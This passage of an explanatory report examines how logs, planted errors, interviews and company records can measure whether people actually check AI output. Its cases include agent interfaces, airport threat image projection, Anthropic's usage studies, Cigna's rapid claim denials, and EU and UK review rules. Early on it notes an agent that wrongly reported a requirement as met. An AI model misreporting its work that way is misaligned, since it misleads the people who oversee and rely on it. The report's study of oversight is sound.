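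| | Ordinary record | New interface | *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when catching an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface because participants rejected two correct answers when using the ordinary record. A log of time would still have favoured the new interface, and so would a satisfaction survey, because participants liked its checklist and links and felt more confident overall.

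Participants' confidence also became a worse sign of whether they had accepted a wrong answer. With the ordinary record, they were much less confident when they accepted a wrong answer (3.6) than when they accepted a right one (5.1). With the new interface, the two averages were almost equal, at 4.8 and 4.7. The checklist may have contributed because it was based on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met had a green tick beside it.

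With 12 participants, these results are tentative. The interval for time includes zero, and that comparison covers only 13 judgements per interface, selected because the participant had caught the error. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero. The study also cannot rule out a large improvement in accuracy.

### Checking by using the evidence

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) argue in *HANSEL* that reading an agent's record is too passive a way to check its work. In 96 runs by web agents, they found that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for verifying the answer. Their tool, HANSEL, uses a language model to select the web pages an agent relied on. It then reopens them live, with the agent's searches and filters in place, and highlights the relevant parts in red. If a user asks for apartments in Detroit and the agent searches in nearby Highland Park, the user can see the wrong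 location and correct it on the same page.

Fourteen participants checked eight answers, four of them wrong, and had to submit the right answer each time. They used HANSEL for half of the tasks and an ordinary chat interface with source links for the rest. The agent's step-by-step record was available in both.

Participants who submitted a correct answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it, and they reported less effort with it. They answered correctly in 82.1% of tasks with HANSEL and 75.0% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). When the agent was wrong, they submitted the correct answer 19 times out of 28 with HANSEL and 17 times without it.

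If the answers are treated as independent, the interval for that last difference runs from about 18 percentage points worse to 32 points better. A study would need about 350 wrong answers per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%. Small studies like these two can often detect a change in speed but not a useful change in the number of errors caught.

Zhang and colleagues also coded the screen recordings. Participants visited fewer web pages with HANSEL, and they never left the tool in 23 of the 46 tasks they got right, compared with two of 42 with the ordinary interface. There was no sign that they caught fewer errors with HANSEL, although measuring checking by page visits or minutes would suggest that they were less careful.

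Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7, while accuracy changed much less. Some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the expected steps and then accepted its answer. HANSEL also left out about one in seven of the pages the researchers had marked as evidence, so a user who looks only at its selection can't find an error on a missing page.

### What questions add, and what they change

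Planted errors show whether someone caught a mistake but not why. Researchers can ask, though the question may affect what the person does next.

A recall test measures whether a person took in the information. In AutoCAMS, it helped identify students who had opened a decisive reading without taking it in. The questions have to come after the decision, because asking about the nitrogen flow beforehand would tell people where to look. Even then, people who have taken one quiz may read the next plan in order to remember it, so the first quiz is the best guide to how they normally read.

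Thinking aloud can reveal that people noticed something but didn't act on it. While checking the aquarium prices, one of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants noted that the agent wasn't on the official website and then said, "I'm just gonna trust it." In a log, this person would have looked the same as someone who hadn't noticed. But talking takes time, and explaining a decision may lead people to reconsider it. The times in the researchers' second study include the talking, so they are a poor guide to how long people would take to review an answer at work.

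Interviews can correct a misreading of the log. Participants often opened HANSEL's pages in a separate browser, which looks like extra checking, but six said this was because the page inside the tool was too small to read. But interviews depend on memory, and people may want to seem careful.

Surveys have the same weaknesses but reach many more people. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Many said they check AI output, for example against other online sources. This suggests that people know checking is advisable, but it doesn't show how often they check or how many mistakes they find.

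Tao, McCarthy and Dow (2026), in *What Happened and Why?*, propose asking users the reason for an action when they take it. If a designer quickly undoes several AI suggestions, the software might show a small box with the question "Wrong shape or wrong style?" The answer immediately adjusts the next suggestion, which gives the designer an incentive to respond. The software stores the answer with the log and the state of the screen, so an analyst can connect the action to a motive.

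Tao and colleagues do not report a user study of their proposal, and they acknowledge that badly timed questions may distract people and that asking may bias their behaviour. Signs of trouble, such as repeated undoing or giving up, trigger the questions, so someone who quietly approves a plan would never see one. A company could ask a random sample of users why they approved a plan, just after they click, and compare their later behaviour with that of users it didn't ask.

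In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most without increasing mental effort, while asking both questions seemed not to help, or even to do harm. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, so a company that chose by popularity would pick the less effective question. If a company adds the question about assumptions to measure how well users check, it may also improve their checking, and the results won't describe users who never see the question.

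### Fake weapons in real luggage

Planted errors also have practical problems. They may not resemble real errors, they may be frequent enough to change how people behave, and they could do damage in live work. Airports have dealt with these problems for decades through threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons and bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags.

The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitoring and industrial inspection. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, Cormier and Fobes (1996) planned a trial for the US government with a machine that detects explosives. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that US checkpoints would soon get threat image projection, which officials hoped would make screeners more diligent.

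In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million fake threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added a fake to 2.9% of bags. When screeners suspected a threat, they pressed a button, and the system immediately showed whether it had inserted one. If it had, they examined the bag again without the fake.

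The fake threat exists only on the screen, so a screener who misses it has not let a weapon through. A planted error in an AI's plan is more dangerous, because the agent may act on it. The software would have to block the faulty step even after approval and then show the user the correct plan. If the error were in a draft email, the software would have to intervene before the message was sent.

Removing the fake still leaves some risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter only fake threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no fake. Airports therefore also run covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

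Screeners who caught more fakes also did better in these 1,184 covert tests. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of fakes caught went with an increase of almost half in the odds of passing. The share of fakes caught therefore helps to distinguish better screeners from worse ones. But it overstates how many real threats they find, because screeners caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the fakes.

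Planted errors can be easy to recognise as fakes. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from one airport, and 34% of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where nobody would hide it. If screeners learn to look for such flaws, their scores no longer measure how well they find weapons. An error that a researcher writes into an AI's text may stand out in the same way, which is a good reason to use the AI's own mistakes instead.

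How often errors appear also affects behaviour. People are worse at spotting rare targets, and airports insert fake threats partly to make threats less rare. This helps security, but the results then describe screeners who expect fakes. Very frequent errors could also drive people away from an AI tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of diagrams, and people who saw more errors used it less.

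Judging one person reliably takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues estimate that about 100 fakes per screener give a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual. Reaching that level took 159 fakes in the first half-year. In the European Union, screeners who score too low must undergo further training.

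A screener who sees one fake in every 34 bags will see 100 fakes in about 3,400 bags. At the same rate, a manager who approves 20 plans a day would need about 170 working days to see 100 planted errors. So for most office work, planted errors are better suited to comparing designs or whole teams than to judging one employee.

The test also became less informative as scores improved. By the last half-year, reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 189 fakes instead of 93, because most screeners were catching nearly all of them. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since the airport's two libraries held about 1,000 images each and the airport replaced as few as 10% a year. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library that represents the items screeners must find.

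The airport data have no usable false-alarm rate, so Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate d′. The system counted rejected bags, but screeners often reject a bag for another good reason, such as a large bottle of liquid. A company would have the same problem in live work, because a user may reject a correct plan after changing their mind about what they want. A laboratory can avoid this problem. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned to compare real and fake threats by counting hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections.

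### Combining tasks with logs

A controlled task with known answers can include both faulty and correct output. Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant code with no defect, code with a silent defect that passed the visible checks, and code with a blatant defect that failed them. Someone who fixes the blatant defect but misses the silent one can evidently repair code once a check fails, which suggests that they have trouble finding the problem.

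Logs can then help explain the results. In Zhi and Lee's essay experiment, early access to the chatbot improved essays when time was short but went with worse essays when there was enough time. People with early access added few arguments of their own when they had more time, which may explain the worse essays. Copying is a less likely explanation, because the logs showed that direct copying was rare in every group.

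Zhi and Lee also suggest dividing the log into phases. They counted the documents people opened before starting to write separately from those opened afterward, because a single total would not show whether people went back to their sources. For the office manager's plan, this would mean counting the database searches she made after the plan appeared but before she approved it separately from those she made later.

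Her company could randomly assign staff to the open or the closed panel and give everyone the same mix of correct and faulty plans. It could then compare the errors caught and the false alarms to see which panel led to better decisions, and check the log to see what the people who caught errors had done differently. If they had usually searched the database before approving, the company would have some reason to track such searches in everyday work. It could stop counting clicks if these people had clicked in the panel no more often than those who missed the errors.

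## Records from deployed AI systems as evidence of human oversight

Most experiments on checking involve a few dozen people who know that researchers are watching them. AI companies' records avoid both problems because they cover millions of ordinary sessions. But the companies usually don't know which outputs were wrong or what users did outside the product.

### Fewer questions about finished work

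For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. The company started from a list of 24 behaviours that it considers signs of safe and effective use of AI. Only 11 are visible in a chat, including checking facts, pointing out missing context and asking Claude to explain its reasoning. The other 13, such as considering the consequences of sharing an AI's work, happen outside it. An AI model read each conversation and recorded which of the 11 were present.

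In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced an artefact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave more direction in these conversations. For instance, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were less likely to identify missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1). Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, because each has a standard error of at most about 1.5 points, whatever the underlying rates.

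Anthropic suggests three possible reasons. Artefacts may look so finished that people see no need to question them. The tasks may be ones where factual precision matters less, such as designing an interface. Or people may check artefacts where the company can't see them, by "running code, testing an app elsewhere, sharing a draft with a colleague".

A small number of users who checked the output outside the chat could explain the gaps. The largest gap, 5.2 points, amounts to about 63 of the 1,209 conversations, and the other two to about 45 and 37. If one user in twenty found out what was missing by opening the document or running the program, and so never asked about it in the chat, the largest gap would almost disappear.

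Checks on artefacts are especially likely to be undercounted, because a test outside the chat tends to leave a trace only when it fails. A user who runs Claude's program and gets an error will probably paste the error into the chat. If the program works, she has no reason to write anything. Someone who asked a question about history has nothing to run, so she is likely to do more of her checking by asking further questions in the chat.

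Conversations in which users refined the work over several exchanges were 5.6 times as likely to include a question about Claude's reasoning, and Anthropic advises people to keep a conversation going. Part of that difference may arise because longer conversations give users more chances to ask. Short conversations don't explain why users checked less when there was an artefact, however, because they refined their work more often in those conversations. The sample also left out single exchanges, so it doesn't include anyone who read one answer and compared it with a textbook.

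Anthropic acknowledges most of this, including that people may check a claim against their own knowledge without typing anything, but its summary and advice are less careful. The summary states that when AI produces artefacts, users are "less likely to question its reasoning", and the advice section refers to "lower rates of critical evaluation". Neither mentions that Anthropic could only count evaluation that people typed into the chat. The data support the narrower claim that people who receive an artefact raise fewer critical points in the same conversation. To find out whether they also check less, Anthropic could ask a random sample of users a day later what they did with the artefact.

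### How a classifier codes a silent reader

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied 249,834 Claude conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis and gave the Stanford researchers only aggregated results. An AI classifier sorted the conversations by whether the user mainly used the output directly, tried to understand it, adapted it, criticised it or rejected it. It also rated the stakes of each task by how reversible a mistake would be, who would see it and how much harm it could do.

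Users used AI output directly in 21% of conversations about the least important tasks and 13% of those about the most important. Adapting the output was the most common category at every level of importance. Shao and colleagues conclude that users actively rework AI output, and do so more when the task is more important.

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI system for a contract clause, spends twenty minutes comparing it with the law, finds it correct and pastes it into the contract without writing anything more in the chat. The classifier's instructions define direct use as appearing to copy or use the output "with no follow-up questions, edits, or modifications", so her conversation fits the definition, as does that of a colleague who pastes the clause without reading it.

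The classifier has a further category for conversations in which engagement can't be assessed, but the researchers' example suggests that it wouldn't put the two lawyers there. In the example, a user asks for a story and the chatbot writes one. The researchers count this as direct use because "the conversation ends without correction or adaptation", though the user may have copied the story, read it with pleasure or closed the window.

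Shao and colleagues note in a footnote that true direct use is probably lower than their figures, because people may edit the output after leaving the chat. People may also check it then, so the 13% is not an estimate of how many high-stakes outputs went unchecked. The true share could also be higher than 13%, since a user who asked for a friendlier tone may count as adapting the output without having checked any facts.

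Direct use could also fall as the stakes rise for reasons unrelated to how carefully people check the output. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the least important tasks. A complicated legal problem takes more explaining than a birthday message, and each extra message makes a conversation less likely to qualify as direct use.

The researchers interpret one of their results in two opposite ways. The share of conversations in which users mainly sought to understand the output rose from 11% for consequential tasks to 21% for high-stakes ones, while adapting fell from 60% to 52%. In the results section, they write that high-stakes users "scrutinize output most closely before relying on it". In the conclusion, they warn that the same shift might lead to a "weakening of human oversight precisely where it matters most". Both interpretations are possible, because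 someone who asks what a clause means may be about to find a mistake in it or may know too little to find one. The "understanding" category is also broad. In their example, a person asks what a rollercoaster nosedive feels like, what a graviton is, and then what a gravitational ride is.

To test the classifier, the researchers labelled ten public conversations by hand for each set of categories. Its labels matched theirs 56% of the time at first, and they rewrote its instructions until all the labels matched on the same conversations. Even with new conversations, ten matches out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 70%. The main problem, which a larger test would not solve, is that the researchers and the classifier both worked only from the transcripts. Matching labels can show that the classifier interprets a transcript as a person would, but not what the user did after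 reading the answer.

### Automatic approval and interruptions

People who work with an agent can also check its work as it runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can switch to full automatic approval. They can also interrupt the agent during a turn, which is the work it does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

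People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching the agent and intervening when needed, and "aren't necessarily abnegating oversight".

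This is plausible, because a user who turns on automatic approval and leaves can't interrupt anything, so interruptions would fall if everyone did that. But the average number of interruptions could also rise because some people watch more closely while others stop watching.

The default setting is another possible explanation. New users start with manual approval because Anthropic chose it, so their record reflects the company's caution as well as their own. Manual approval also lets them refuse a bad command when asked, while users with automatic approval have to interrupt the agent. People who switch to automatic approval could therefore interrupt more often without objecting more often.

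A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that experience changes only which setting people choose, and that they interrupt a share *m* of turns with manual approval and a share *a* with automatic approval. If sessions of both kinds have equally many turns, then

0.8·m + 0.2·a = 5%

0.6·m + 0.4·a = 9%

The solution is m = 1% and a = 21%. The change of setting could therefore explain the entire rise only if people interrupt 21 times as often with automatic approval. If they interrupt three times as often, the rate would rise only from 5% to about 6.4%, and most of the increase would need another explanation. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the interruption rate for each setting.

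Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. They may also be a different kind of person from newcomers. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the report appeared five months later. Someone would have to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 in that time. Many of the newcomers will never use the tool that much, so the figures don't show how any one person changed.

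In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Claude judged that users stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. In 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements. If the 32% holds for experienced users, they interrupt to supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns. The data don't include how often the agent goes wrong, so they can't show whether that is enough.

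Press accounts interpreted these figures differently. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that experienced users interrupt more "when something seems unusual", which presents Anthropic's interpretation as an observation. The Decoder wrote that these users "don't intervene much more often". The rise from 5% to 9% is only four percentage points, but a relative increase of 80%.

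Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell instead, from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The company presents both this fall and the rise among its customers as good signs. Both interpretations may be right, but a count that can support the same conclusion by rising or falling is weak evidence on its own. For the staff, the higher success rate suggests that people intervened less because the agent had improved, although Claude also judged whether it had succeeded. There is no comparable measure for the customers.

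Anthropic also estimated how often people were involved in the actions of agents that other companies build on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of these actions. Staff checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that it sometimes marked human involvement where there was none, so the company treats its estimates as upper bounds. But customers may also review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see, so the true rate of human review could be higher or lower.

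Anthropic uses these findings to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action, which it says would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The practitioner who had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter" is a reason to take this argument seriously. But Anthropic did not compare how many harmful actions get through when people approve each action and when they only watch, so its data don't show that watching is safer.

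### A denial every 1.2 seconds

Records from some institutions leave much less room for doubt. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PXDX, a program used by Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. PXDX compared the diagnosis in a claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for it. The program was simpler than a language model, but company doctors had to sign off on its output. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

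According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used this system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

Such a short average time is strong evidence because it is enough to read only about five words at the average reading speed. The average could include a few careful reviews among many quick ones, but if a proper review takes at least a minute, no more than 2% of the claims can have had one. Reaching even 2% would require the doctors to have spent no time on the other 98%.

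Even if the 1.2 seconds measured only the signature, the doctors are very unlikely to have studied the files beforehand, because they had too many claims to process. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If she had worked eight hours every weekday and done nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. Former Cigna doctors also told the reporters that they signed denials in batches without opening the files, and one said that 50 took ten seconds.

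The time records, the workload and the interviews all indicate that the doctors did not review individual cases, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said it was meant to catch unneeded or even harmful care, and a well-made list could do that without a doctor reading each file. One patient, himself a physician, appealed against the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an independent reviewer then overturned it. One case can't establish the error rate, and neither could the number of successful appeals, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

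Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was designed to speed up payment for certain routine screenings and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

European and UK rules require more than putting a person's name on a decision. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design systems classified as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system. A log can show that the override button works and that somebody has used it, but finding out whether overseers understand the system's limits requires testing them.

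EU data-protection law also restricts significant decisions made without human involvement. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the Dutch regulator fined Uber 825 million euros for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 without adequate human review. Uber said it would appeal.

The UK now takes a more permissive approach to automated decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that rules in force since 5 February 2026 replaced a general ban with a framework of safeguards. An organisation can either keep a person meaningfully involved or automate the decision and offer safeguards, such as a way to contest it. It therefore needs to know which it is doing.

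*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, sets out what meaningful human involvement requires. The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, be able to influence it, have the authority to alter it, be trained to understand the system, and take the relevant data into account. Reviewers should do this for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks, and the organisation should record how the person was involved. The ICO will use the guidance to inform a statutory code, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

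Ordinary records can provide evidence for most of these criteria. Time stamps show whether the review came before the decision took effect, access rights show who could change the decision, and staff files show who had training. It is much harder to establish whether the reviewer took the data into account.

Most of the employers the ICO dealt with believed that their recruitment software only supported decisions made by people, but the evidence indicated that the software was in practice making the decisions. The regulator's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who sees each applicant's answers along with a red, amber or green score. He is trained to review everyone, but he only glances at applicants scored red before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated.

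A log would show the manager's name, a time and a click for a rejection he made without thinking, just as it would for one he had thought about. The ICO's standard also doesn't test accuracy. A manager could reject the right people at a glance and still fail it because he hadn't weighed their answers, while another could read every word, meet the standard and choose badly.

The UK's ICO has asked for information about AI agents on six themes, including logging, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*.

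### When a reviewer always agrees

Many organisations track the override rate, the share of AI decisions that a reviewer changes or rejects. The audit advice in the ICO's *Human review* is to log every override and the reason for it. An older ICO post, summarised by Data Protection Report (2019), said that monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Checking for evidence of assessment is essential because a reviewer may always agree out of carelessness or because the system is reliable. Similarly, a low edit rate may mean that the drafts have improved.

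Constant agreement is more suspicious when the AI is wrong more often. Suppose a reviewer has agreed with 200 decisions in a row, and that before seeing this record we thought the reviewer equally likely to be careful or careless. Suppose also that a careful reviewer would catch 80% of errors and never reject a correct decision, while a careless one would approve everything unread.

| AI error rate | Chance that a careful reviewer agrees 200 times in a row | Probability that this reviewer is careless |
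|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 85% | 54% |
| 1% | 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 0.03% | Over 99.9% |

If an AI system is wrong one time in twenty, a reviewer who agrees with 200 outputs in a row has almost certainly missed errors. The same record is almost no evidence about the reviewer if the system is very reliable, because there may have been no errors to catch. An organisation that doesn't know its AI's error rate can't tell which case applies.

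Setting a minimum override rate would not ensure that reviewers check decisions. A careless reviewer could reject every twentieth decision without looking and report an override rate of 5%, but would catch only about 5% of the errors. Requiring written reasons makes this harder, though reviewers can copy them. A heavy caseload may keep even a conscientious reviewer from looking properly, so the ICO advises organisations to keep caseloads manageable. It also suggests exercises in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information, a form of planted error.

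A more direct check is to take a random sample of decisions on which the reviewer agreed with the AI and have a second person judge the same cases without seeing either answer. If 300 sampled decisions all turn out to be right, the error rate among all such decisions is probably below 1%. That is good evidence that the organisation's decisions are sound, but to know whether to credit the reviewer or the AI, it also has to measure how often the AI is wrong before review.

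### What an oversight report should state

A company that reports on human oversight can include the information readers need to interpret its numbers. For example, the office manager's employer might publish the following (all figures are invented for illustration).

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Events logged | Display of the plan, edits, approvals and rejections. Approvals that came from a setting have a separate code. The log does not cover reading or database searches. |
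| Default view | The panel is open and shows the whole plan without scrolling. Before 3 March it started closed. |
| AI error rate | Specialists examined 400 randomly chosen plans before staff saw them. Sixteen (4%) had a serious error. |
| Independent check | Staff reviewed the same 400 plans without knowing the specialists' verdicts. They rejected 6 of the 16 faulty plans and 12 of the 384 correct ones. |

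The first two entries show which kinds of checking the log would miss and which approvals came from a setting. They also show that click rates from before and after 3 March should not be compared.

The last two entries show that staff caught 38% of the faulty plans, but there were only 16, so the 95% interval runs from about 18% to 61%. Because real errors are rare, the company would need thousands of plans, or planted errors, to measure the catch rate precisely.

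Staff rejected 18 of the 400 plans, but the independent check showed that 12 of those 18 were correct and that staff had accepted ten of the 16 faulty plans. Without that check, the 4.5% override rate could suggest that staff were catching nearly every error, because it is close to the AI's 4% error rate.
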